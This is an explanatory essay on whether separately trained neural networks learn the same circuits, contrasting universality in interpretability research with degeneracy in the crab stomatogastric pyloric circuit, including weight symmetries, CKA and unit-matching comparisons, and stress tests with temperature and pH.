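# Do neural networks learn the same circuits? Universality in artificial networks and degeneracy in biological ones

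## What it means for two networks to share a circuit

Universality is the hypothesis that artificial neural networks trained separately on similar tasks develop the same internal mechanisms. Degeneracy, a term from biology, means that different structures perform the same function. Interpretability researchers first argued for universality from networks that classify images, while neuroscientists found degeneracy in, among other places, the small circuit that drives a crab's stomach. Whether findings about one model apply to the next depends on which of the two better describes trained networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that if circuits recur, lessons from small models will transfer to the large ones in use, and that if circuits do not recur, researchers should turn to automated methods that can examine each large model directly.

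### Networks and their parts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones.

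A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. "Two seeds" is shorthand for two networks of the same design trained separately with different seeds. Such networks usually perform almost equally well, which *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) lists among the open puzzles of deep learning. Similar performance doesn't establish whether they work the same way inside.

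A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at some place in an image. A single unit sometimes represents a feature, but often a unit responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of one neuron that is active for both cats and cars. In such cases the feature may correspond to a direction in activation space. If a layer has 500 units, their activations on one input are the coordinates of a point in 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

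The transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text. This list, called the residual stream, is a running sum of activations to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. They alternate with feed-forward layers of ordinary units, and both read from the residual stream and write back to it.

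Activations show what a component responds to, but not what the network uses it for. To test that, researchers ablate the component, which means they remove or overwrite it and measure what the network loses. Chughtai and colleagues did this on a small network that they believed they had fully explained. Ablating the parts that their explanation relied on destroyed performance, while ablating the parts that they took for noise did not raise the loss (the measure of error) and often lowered it.

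### Universality, degeneracy and redundancy

Bereska and Gavves distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that networks trained in similar ways learn the same specific features and circuits. Weak universality holds that networks draw on a common family of solutions, but that which member each one learns is partly arbitrary and may depend on the seed, the architecture and the training settings. A single well-documented exception is enough to undermine the strong claim. The weak claim is harder to refute, since almost any difference can be treated as another member of the family. It has definite content only when researchers can describe the family independently of the networks they then check against it.

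Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same result. The standard example is the genetic code. DNA specifies each amino acid in a protein with a sequence of three letters, and there are 64 such sequences for only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids can be specified in several ways. Redundancy, by contrast, means that identical copies of an element perform the same function, a distinction that Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov (2016) also draw in *Variability of Neuronal Responses*. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares a boat with twin engines, which has redundancy, to a boat with sails and oars, which has degeneracy. Bad fuel stops both engines, but the oars still work when there is no wind to fill the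 sails. Degenerate elements can therefore look interchangeable until they are tested under unusual conditions.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"The same function from different circuits" can describe three quite separate findings.

Universality is a claim about comparisons between separately trained networks or separate animals. The work on the crab's stomach belongs here too, because it concerns differences from one animal to the next.

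Researchers can also compare parts of a single network. If a model keeps an ability after a researcher ablates an attention head, another head may be able to do the same work. The genetic code is degenerate in this sense, because several codons can specify the same amino acid within one cell. Finding a spare head in one model gives no evidence about which heads would form in a model trained from a different random seed.

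The last comes from comparing rival explanations of a single network. Two research groups may propose incompatible circuits for one behavior of one model, and both proposals may pass every test they apply. This is non-identifiability. Only the explanations vary, since there is one set of weights. Non-identifiability can also look like a difference between networks. If one group examines seed A, another examines seed B and they report different circuits, the seeds may differ, or the groups may have picked different explanations that both fit either seed.

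### Levels of description

Whether two systems are "the same" also depends on the level at which they are compared. Five levels recur in the literature on artificial and biological networks.

| Level | Artificial network | Nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Weights | Conductances: how easily each type of ion channel or synapse passes current |
| Single components | A unit or an attention head | A neuron |
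| Activity patterns | Activations across a layer | Firing across a group of neurons |
| Algorithm | The steps from input to answer | The steps from stimulus to response |
| Input-output behavior | The label given to an image, the next word of a text | A movement, a song |

If two networks have the same architecture and the same weights, they match at every other level of description too. But a match at a higher level, such as behavior, does not guarantee a match at a lower one. For example, one program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both give the same answer with different algorithms. Biologists have found similar differences at several levels. Chervyakov and colleagues describe parametric degeneracy, where different conductances give similar activity; dynamical degeneracy, where different activity gives the same behavior;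 and structural degeneracy, where different groups of neurons perform the same function. *Multistability and metastability*, an article on coordination in the brain, makes the broader claim that degeneracy holds at every conceivable level of description.

### Swapping neurons

In artificial networks some of the disagreement at the level of weights is trivial, and a network with two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) is enough to show it. Let it take one number, x, and compute:

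- neuron 1 = ReLU(2x)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(x − 1)
- output = 3 × neuron 1 − 4 × neuron 2

For x = 3 the neurons have activations 6 and 2, and the output is 18 − 8 = 10. Now exchange the two neurons, along with the weights that lead into and out of them:

- neuron 1 = ReLU(x − 1)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(2x)
- output = −4 × neuron 1 + 3 × neuron 2

The activations are now 2 and 6, and the output is still −8 + 18 = 10. The two versions also give the same output as each other for every other x, because they add the same two terms in a different order. Yet they differ in every weight and bias when compared entry by entry. The input weights have gone from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the biases from (0, −1) to (−1, 0) and the output weights from (3, −4) to (−4, 3).

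Ignoring this symmetry gives meaningless results. At x = 3, both versions output 10, but ablating "neuron 1" changes the output to −8 in the first and to 18 in the second. Averaging the two sets of weights produces a network that outputs −4 for the same input. In *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, Bernard (2023) warns neuroscientists about the same mistake, using the example of a machine that computes the square root of 4 and returns sometimes 2 and sometimes −2. Its average output is near 0, which is not a square root of 4.

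A reordering of a hidden layer can be written as a permutation matrix $P$. If $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases leading into the layer and $V$ the weights leading out of it, replacing them with $W' = PW$, $b' = Pb$ and $V' = VP^{\top}$ leaves the network's function unchanged, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately and $P^{\top}P = I$. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, compared with an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Only the seed determines which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches. A published list of important neurons by number therefore can't be applied to a network trained from another seed until someone aligns the two orderings. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) makes this point formally for the feed-forward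 layers of language models.

In some cases, a good part of the difference between networks trained from different random seeds is only the order of their units. Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks separately, reordered the units of one to match the other, and then blended the weights. For a pair of ResNets, a common type of image network, trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other without the loss rising above its level at the two ends. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, some rise remained after reordering. They also constructed networks that no reordering can connect in this way, so reordering is not guaranteed to remove all of the difference.

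### Rotating activation space

A transformer's residual stream can be changed in more ways without changing what the network computes, because no ReLU acts on its coordinates one by one. Components only read weighted sums of the coordinates and add to them. Suppose the stream holds the two numbers (3, 4), and a head reads the first by applying the weights (1, 0). If we rotate the whole space by 90 degrees, the stream holds (−4, 3). If we also rotate the head's reading weights, to (0, 1), the head still gets 3.

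*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, states the general rule that a model's function does not change if one multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation $R$ and every matrix that reads from it by $R^{\top}$. The rule holds for any rotation but needs a normalization step that commutes with rotation. RMSNorm, which divides the whole vector by its root mean square, meets this condition in its basic form because rotating a vector does not change its length. The rule does not extend to the inside of a feed-forward layer, because ReLU gives a different result on rotated coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) combines the symmetries of one transformer layer, which are reordering its heads, reordering its feed-forward units and rotating its residual stream.

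Rotated copies of a model exist as a matter of algebra, but whether training from two different random seeds produces models that are rotated copies of each other is an empirical question. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint that studies models up to the small Pythia-70m, proposes that the models' activations match after rotation, but reports that their weights do not.

Permuted or rotated copies of a network agree on every possible input, so changing the conditions cannot distinguish them. It might distinguish degenerate circuits, which may agree only over the range tested so far.

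### Matching units one to one

A useful comparison has to account for the symmetries, and one way to do this is to pair up the units. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records every unit's activations and computes the correlation between each unit of network A and each unit of network B. An algorithm then searches for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) credits an early version of this method to Li and colleagues (2015). In the two-neuron example, the method matches each neuron to its counterpart with a correlation of 1.

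Matching individual units can identify shared features when the units are reordered, but it can miss them when the activations are rotated. Suppose network A has two units with uncorrelated activations u and v of equal variance, and network B has the same signals rotated by 45 degrees, as (u − v)/√2 and (u + v)/√2. The best pairing reaches correlations of only 0.71. If a rotation spreads each of 100 such signals evenly over 100 units, the correlations drop to 0.1, though no information is lost. A low score may therefore mean that the networks have different features, or the same features in different mixtures. Even when a score is high, the two units can be active on the same inputs but still affect later layers differently.

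### Comparing whole spaces with CKA

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, gives up on individual units. For each network it builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, and then it compares the two tables. Let $X$ be the activations of one layer in network A, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same for network B, both shifted so that every column averages zero. In the linear version that Kornblith and colleagues mostly use,

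$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariation of every unit in A with every unit in B, and the denominator rescales the result. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and the layers may have different numbers of units. Rotation, reordering and uniform scaling leave it unchanged, so the 45-degree example scores exactly 1.

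Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which ought to be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the older methods based on canonical correlation 15.1% at best. This is good evidence that networks with different starting weights share the broad geometry of their layers. But the test only requires the right layer to score higher than the wrong ones, which it can do without having the same features.

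CKA can miss differences between networks largely because it weights each direction in proportion to its variance in both networks, so high-variance directions dominate the score. Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 10, and each has a second direction with variance 1 that is unrelated to the other's. Half of the dimensions disagree, but CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. A circuit that uses a low-variance direction could therefore be missing from one network without visibly changing the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which researchers deleted directions from a network's activations and CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had fallen by over 15 percent. Small samples also inflate the score, a problem that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses.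 With far more units than inputs, even random activations can look alike, because in both networks every input is about equally far from every other.

Low CKA scores can also be misleading. According to the same survey, moving the activations for a single input far enough can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, without making the classes any harder to tell apart. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can similarly lower the score. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were explicitly trained to have low CKA and achieved it, while their output behavior stayed very similar. Unit matching and CKA use only recorded activations, so a researcher still has to ablate matched components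 in both networks to show that they do the same job.

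## Neuroscience finds many circuit settings behind one rhythm, 1999 to 2010

Neuroscientists often assumed that a circuit works only if its neurons and synapses have particular settings. In keeping with this view, they treated the differences between healthy animals as noise, either averaging measurements over many animals or comparing each animal only with itself before and after a treatment. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked whether these differences were an essential characteristic of the nervous system. They used a computer model of a circuit in the lobster's stomach to find out how much the settings could differ before the circuit stopped working.

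Measurements had already given some reason for doubt. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances in the inferior cardiac neuron of the crab *Cancer borealis*. Researchers can identify this neuron in every animal, and it has a characteristic firing pattern, yet the three conductances varied by factors of 2.9, 3.1 and 4.0 across 22 ganglia (clusters of neurons). Some of the data had appeared in 1999.

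Edelman and Gally gave a general reason to expect such differences. They argued that degeneracy is present at every level of biology, from genes and cells to whole populations, and that natural selection both requires it and inevitably produces it. Selection requires working variants to act on, and if only one exact structure could do a job, almost every mutation would be fatal. Selection produces degeneracy because it acts on how well an organism performs, so structural differences that don't affect performance can accumulate. This second point seems to apply to artificial networks too, since training responds mainly to a network's errors and much less to how the network produces its outputs. But the argument doesn't show how large the differences will be in any particular circuit. To find that out, researchers needed a circuit they could measure piece by piece.

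### The pyloric circuit

The pyloric circuit drives contractions of the pylorus, a part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. It belongs to the stomatogastric ganglion and has four main types of neuron.

| Neuron | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior burster (AB) | 1 | Sets the pace and inhibits LP and PY through fast synapses that use glutamate |
| Pyloric dilator (PD) | 2 | Fires together with AB and inhibits LP and PY through slow synapses that use acetylcholine |
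| Lateral pyloric (LP) | 1 | Fires second |
| Pyloric (PY) | 5 to 8 in lobsters, 3 to 5 in crabs | Fires third |

Each neuron fires in bursts, which are short volleys of voltage spikes. AB and the two PD neurons are electrically connected and burst together without input from the rest of the circuit. While they are active, they silence LP and PY. When their burst ends, LP and PY fire on the rebound, because they are briefly more excitable after inhibition stops. LP recovers first, since most of its inhibition comes through the fast synapse, while PY receives more through the slow one. PY then fires and inhibits LP, and the next burst of AB and PD begins the cycle again. This order, PD then LP then PY, repeats about once a second.

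This circuit is suitable for comparing animals because it has few neurons, researchers know how they connect, and the rhythm continues after the ganglion is removed from the animal. Researchers can also match neurons across animals, since an LP neuron in one crab corresponds to the LP neuron in the next. The reordering problem of artificial networks therefore hardly arises, and a difference in settings between two crabs can't be an effect of labeling.

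### Twenty million versions of a three-cell model

Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model neurons. One stood for AB and both PD neurons, one for LP, and one for all the PY neurons. Seven inhibitory synapses connected them: a fast and a slow one from AB/PD to each of LP and PY, one from LP back to AB/PD, and one in each direction between LP and PY.

For each synapse, the model calculates the current in the receiving neuron as

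$$I_s = g_s\, s\,(V_{\text{post}} - E_s)$$

Here $g_s$ is the synapse's strength (its maximal conductance), $s$ is how active the synapse is, from 0 to 1, $V_{\text{post}}$ is the receiving neuron's voltage, and $E_s$ is the voltage toward which the synapse pulls that neuron. If a fully active synapse has a strength of 30 nanosiemens (nS), the receiving neuron is at −50 millivolts and $E_s$ is −70 millivolts, the current is 30 × 20 = 600 picoamperes. This current lowers the neuron's voltage, moving it further from the level at which the neuron fires. After the sending neuron falls silent, $s$ decays with a time constant of 40 milliseconds at the glutamate synapses and 100 milliseconds at the acetylcholine synapses.

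The model neurons came from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million models that differed in the maximal conductances of eight currents. Prinz and colleagues selected five AB/PD neurons, five LP neurons and six PY neurons that behaved like the real cells do in isolation. The AB/PD neurons had to burst every one to two seconds on their own. After a weak inhibition, LP neurons had to rebound within 250 milliseconds and PY neurons after 300 to 500 milliseconds. The selected neurons of each type still differed considerably. For example, three of the five LP neurons had a calcium-dependent potassium conductance and the other two lacked it.

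Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS, and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. At 0 the synapse is absent, and at 100 it holds the receiving neuron's voltage close to $E_s$ for as long as it is active. The simulations covered every combination:

$$\underbrace{5\times 5\times 6}_{\text{neurons}}\;\times\;\underbrace{5^4\times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

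Running and classifying all of them took several months on a cluster of computers.

Most versions failed. Some had a silent neuron or one that fired without pause, some burst irregularly, and in some PY fired only every second cycle. Others produced three bursts in the wrong order, with PY before LP. This was easy to explain in two networks, where LP received its inhibition mainly through the slow synapse and PY received more of its inhibition through the fast one. Other failures had no obvious explanation. With one fixed set of synapse strengths, swapping the model neurons produced five quite different rhythms.

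Prinz and colleagues then applied two standards. A "pyloric-like" network had to burst regularly in all three neurons. In every cycle, AB/PD had to stop before LP started, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. The stricter standard, "pyloric", used recordings from 99 lobsters. A network had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on 15 measures of timing, such as the cycle period and the length of each burst.

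| Requirement | Versions that met it | Share of all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct firing order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 timing measures in the lobster range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 measures within 10% of one chosen network | 207 to 633, depending on the network | 0.001% to 0.003% |

These shares don't measure how often random settings would work, because the model neurons had already been selected for realistic behavior, which raises the success rate, and the researchers chose the spacing of the synapse strengths. The variety among the successful networks is more informative. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a rhythm that met the strict standard, and six of the seven synapses took every tested strength, from absent to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of the successful networks. Earlier experiments had found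 that this synapse is also weak in the real circuit.

In the most demanding test, shown in the last row of the table, Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow pyloric network and searched for others that matched each one to within 10% on all 15 measures. Even within these groups, most synapses covered the full range of strengths, and all the LP and PY neurons appeared. Only the choice of AB/PD neuron differed between the groups, which fits its role as the pacemaker. In one illustrated pair, the voltage traces look almost the same, although every conductance compared differs by at least a factor of three.

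Part of this result is expected, because the model has many more settings than separate outputs. It has 31 settings, namely eight conductances in each of three neurons and seven synapse strengths. Six of the 15 timing measures (the period, the three burst lengths and the two gaps between bursts) determine the other nine. Many different settings will therefore usually give the same result. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, a later study of the pyloric rhythm, makes this point about neural circuits in general. Counting settings and outputs doesn't show how far apart the solutions lie, but the simulations showed that in this model they are not all small variations on one design.

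### Why an average of working circuits can fail

When many settings work, averaging the measurements from several animals can give a circuit that does not work. Suppose that a neuron works only when two of its conductances satisfy $g_1 \times g_2 = 4$. One healthy animal has (1, 4) and another has (4, 1). Their average is (2.5, 2.5), and a neuron built from it fails because 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The working combinations lie on a curve, and the midpoint between two points on a curve is generally not on it. Averaging the logarithms instead would give (2, 2), which works, but researchers who are taking measurements to find the rule would not yet know to do this.

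Golowasch and colleagues found the same failure in a realistic model neuron. They generated 2,000 neurons by choosing five maximal conductances at random and kept the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A neuron built with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

Averaging fails because a second spike within a burst depends on two conductances. The neuron needs enough sodium conductance to produce the spike, and enough of a certain potassium conductance to bring the voltage back down after the first one. If either is too low, the neuron fires only one spike. One of the 164 had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimeter), while another had 50 and 100. The 164 pairs of values form an L when plotted, with one arm along each axis. The average, 283 and 38, falls in the space between the arms, where both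 conductances are high enough for further spikes.

A researcher could not detect this from the usual statistics. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from the region within one standard deviation of the mean, taking the correlations between conductances into account, and only 28% of them fired a single spike per burst. The distribution of either conductance alone did not show two separate groups. The L appears only when a researcher knows both values for the same cell, so measuring sodium in one group of animals and potassium in another would miss it. Averaging did work for neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst, where the average of each group fired the right number.

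Reordering units can make an average of two artificial networks work, but it doesn't help here, because sodium and potassium channels affect the neuron differently and a researcher can't swap their labels. One response is to stop looking for a single typical model. In *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks*, Marder and Taylor (2011) review the problems this variability causes for model builders and, as the title suggests, turn to collections of models.

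### What recordings from real animals showed

The simulations show which settings could produce the rhythm, but real animals might use only a small part of that range. To test this, Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues measured several properties in the same animals, again *Cancer borealis*, in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters* (2009). The crabs had lived in the Atlantic for years, so their circuits were evidently good enough for survival.

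The output also varied from crab to crab. Among 69 crabs, the average cycle length ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, although within one crab it varied by only about 1.5% from cycle to cycle. But each burst started and stopped at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in slow and fast crabs, and the least consistent of these fractions had a standard deviation of 0.05 cycles. In *Animal-to-Animal Variability in Motor Pattern Production in Adults and during Growth*, Bucher, Prinz and Marder (2005) report the same pattern for the 99 adult lobsters whose recordings supplied the strict standard. Cycle length and the number of spikes per burst differed from lobster to lobster, while the relative timing of the bursts stayed fairly constant.

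The underlying circuit settings varied more. In 22 crabs, Goaillard and colleagues separated the inhibition that LP receives into the part from AB and the part from the PD neurons. In 15 crabs, they also measured an inward current that a neuropeptide activates in LP.

| Property of the LP neuron | Mean | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic conductance from AB | 97 nS | 32.5% |
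| Synaptic conductance from PD | 57 nS | 40.5% |
| The two together | 154 nS | 18.9% |
| Peak of the neuropeptide current | 3.19 nA | 38.6% |

The neuropeptide current varied almost sixfold. Goaillard and colleagues also cite earlier work that found two- to fourfold differences between crabs in the potassium currents of identified neurons and in the activity of the genes for their channels.

Goaillard and colleagues give two reasons why measurement error can't account for most of the variation. First, the two PD neurons within a crab had similar gene activity, while PD neurons from different crabs did not. Second, the measurements were strongly correlated with each other and with the rhythm, and random error would have weakened such correlations.

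The strengths of the synapses from AB and PD, for example, had standard deviations of 32 and 23 nS. If the two strengths varied independently, their sum would have a standard deviation of √(32² + 23²), or about 39 nS. The sum actually varied less, with a standard deviation of 29 nS, because crabs with a strong AB synapse tended to have a weak PD synapse (r = −0.46).

Goaillard and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons why a setting can vary without harm. One is that its exact value doesn't matter. For instance, once a synapse is strong enough, making it stronger may change nothing. The other is compensation, where a change in one setting offsets a change in another, as $g_2$ does for $g_1$ in the example above. Both produce a wide spread of values across healthy animals. But altering the setting in a single animal has little effect in the first case, while in the second it upsets the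 balance between that setting and the ones that compensate for it.

Some of the correlations look like compensation. Crabs with a strong PD synapse, which holds LP back, also tended to have a large neuropeptide current, which excites LP (r = 0.56). The current didn't fully offset the synapse, since LP still fired later in the cycle when the PD synapse was strong (r = 0.77). A correlation also doesn't prove that the circuit needs the two properties to vary together. Two channel types may do so only because the same developmental process controls both, and an earlier study of simulated LP neurons had found no strong correlations among the settings that worked. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, used living neurons to test more directly how far changes in synaptic and intrinsic conductances could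 produce a target pattern of activity. They found that such changes can make up for differences in how excitable the neurons are. This shows that compensation is possible, but not how much of the variation between wild crabs arises this way.

### Did the model exaggerate?

Many settings that meet undemanding criteria in a simple model would fail in an animal. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether databases of simulations can settle the matter, and concluded that it was still open. Prinz and colleagues, who call their model semi-realistic, treat each neuron as a single compartment without branches, merge all the PY neurons into one and omit two other cell types. They also judged every network under one set of conditions, and acknowledge that fewer might pass if each also had to work under the neuromodulators that alter the real rhythm.

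The weaker part of the objection is that the criteria were loose. The firing order was easy to produce, since one in five versions could do it, and even the strict standard allowed any period from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. But the groups that matched to within 10% had nearly identical timing, and most of their synapses still covered the full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a more recent study, used a different and more abstract model of the pyloric circuit and required every solution to have similar timing. Seven of its 15 settings still spanned more than 94% of their permitted range. The sample was small, though, and results from an abstract model can't answer the objection that models are too abstract.

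The recordings from crabs provide a partial answer. If the strength of the AB synapse is roughly normally distributed, the figures above put about 95% of crabs between 33 and 161 nS, a fivefold range. In the model, the same synapse could be absent or have any strength up to 100 nS. So the simulations probably overstate how much real circuits differ, although the model represents a lobster and the recordings come from crabs. But researchers have measured severalfold variation in real conductances and synapses, and those measurements don't depend on a model or on how anyone defines a proper rhythm.

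The strongest contrary evidence also comes from living tissue. In *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters*, Szűcs and Selverston reasoned that if every animal balances its currents differently, removing one current should affect each animal differently and make the animals less alike. They blocked the A-current, a potassium current, in the ganglia of spiny lobsters. The rhythm sped up by 52.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points over 12 experiments, and the shape of the PD burst changed in a characteristic way. Blocking the glutamate or the acetylcholine synapses also had consistent effects. The differences between animals did not increase significantly in any of these experiments, and Szűcs and Selverston concluded that the animals regulate their settings tightly.

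The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. With a dozen animals, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate increase in variability, and a standard deviation of about a fifth of the average effect is compatible with real differences in how the lobsters responded. The experiment also inferred the settings from the rhythm, while the crab studies measured them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each animal has its own delicate balance of currents, which would collapse differently from the others. Later experiments tested the same prediction with harsher disturbances, including changes in temperature.

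The two sets of results fit together better if some settings vary more than others. *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022) reports that the parameters that most influenced burst timing varied least between animals, while those with little influence changed along with phase and frequency. The weak synapse from LP to PY in the 2004 simulations is an early example of a setting that can vary little. On this account, some of the variation in the crab data is in settings that hardly affect the rhythm, so a researcher who finds a large difference between two animals has to test its effect before calling it a different solution.

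## What stress tests and wiring maps added, 2010 to 2026

In the conference abstract *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) suggests that every crab has found its own "good enough" solution. If so, crabs with similar stomach rhythms should respond differently to extreme conditions. Marder reports that all the animals cope with large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, but that still larger changes make the rhythm collapse and reveal differences between animals that the normal rhythm had hidden.

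### Warming the crab's stomach circuit

Temperature is a hard test because it alters every channel and synapse at once, and by different amounts. Biologists describe the effect with Q10, the factor by which a quantity grows when the temperature rises by 10°C. If one process has a Q10 of 2 and another has a Q10 of 4, warming by 10°C doubles the first and quadruples the second, so the ratio between them changes by a factor of two. In shallow water in summer, *Cancer borealis* may experience temperatures from 8 to 24°C within a single day, so it can't avoid this problem.

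In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (2010), Tang, Goeritz and colleagues warmed seven crab preparations from 7 to 23°C. The pyloric rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second. But each neuron kept firing in the same part of the cycle, even though the currents that set this timing changed a lot.

| Quantity | Q10 |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the rhythm | 2.32 |
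| Points in the cycle where bursts start and stop | 0.94 to 1.04 |
| Synaptic current into the LP neuron | 2.29 |
| Conductance of the A-current in LP | 1.90 |
| Speed at which the A-current switches off | 3.78 |
| Speed at which the h-current switches on | 3.36 |

The A-current delays LP's firing after inhibition, and the h-current makes it start sooner. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, a review of this work, adds that recordings from intact crabs show the same steady timing, so it is not limited to dissected tissue.

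A circuit that works at one temperature doesn't necessarily keep steady timing at others. Tang and colleagues took 1,270 model neurons that all fired in bursts at 23.5°C but had different conductances, gave every channel's opening and closing rates a Q10 of 2, and simulated the neurons at temperatures down to 7°C. Only 60.5% burst at every temperature and sped up steadily with warming. About two thirds of these, or roughly 41% of the original set, also kept their bursts at a roughly constant fraction of the cycle. Others fired single spikes without pause when cold, or slowed down as they warmed.

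Real crabs therefore probably occupy only part of the range that simulations at one temperature suggest. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* shows that this part still contains more than one solution. The study started with 36 models of the whole circuit, all with a proper rhythm at 10°C, and searched for temperature sensitivities (Q10 values) that would preserve the rhythm as the model warmed. Each solution required 31 conductances and 24 Q10 values, and working combinations are so rare that a random search would almost never find one.

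Removing a component can reveal more when the temperature also changes. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature*, blocked the h-current with cesium and warmed the circuit from 11 to 21°C. With the current blocked, the LP neuron fired earlier in the cycle than usual at 11°C, and warming moved it earlier still, whereas warming did not shift it in untreated preparations. The block also lowered the Q10 of the rhythm's frequency from about 1.75 to 1.35. A test at one temperature would have shown that the current affects LP's timing, but not that it helps keep that timing constant as the temperature changes.

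The steady timing isn't universal among crabs either. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* reports that in the shore crab *Hemigrapsus sanguineus*, the rhythm speeds up between 5 and 21°C and then slows again at 28°C, and the neurons' timing within the cycle shifts. In the species tested earlier, the rhythm kept getting faster until it failed.

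### Acid, alkali and potassium

For *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* (2018), Haley, Hampton and Marder changed the pH of the fluid around 15 stomach ganglia in steps every 15 minutes, from the normal 7.8 down to 5.5 and, separately, up to 10.4. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. In other animals, even moderate acidity can weaken sodium, calcium and potassium currents by up to 60%.

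The preparations differed at extreme pH. One kept its three-part rhythm at pH 10.4, though with fewer spikes per burst. Another became slow and weak at that pH, while a third continued strongly. Both of these fell silent or nearly silent at pH 5.5. Haley and colleagues think different conductances probably explain the variation, but they didn't measure the conductances in these animals, so the explanation rests on the earlier crab studies. They also found that the circuit that drives the crab's heartbeat differed from the stomach circuit in its sensitivity to pH, so a result from one circuit may not hold for another, even in the same animal.

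The rhythm also usually failed in the same order. It weakened, then some neurons dropped out, and then it stopped, and it went through the same stages in reverse when the normal fluid returned. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* looked for such patterns in recordings from 426 crabs under many conditions, divided into 94,844 pieces of 20 seconds each. An algorithm placed similar pieces close together on a two-dimensional map. A little over half of the pieces showed a regular rhythm. The rest formed recognizable groups, such as recordings where PD bursts normally while LP is silent, or where LP skips cycles. A person named the groups by inspection, and algorithms of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, although a second algorithm gave a roughly similar map. Crabs seem to differ in when and how their rhythms fail, but they share a limited set of failure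 types.

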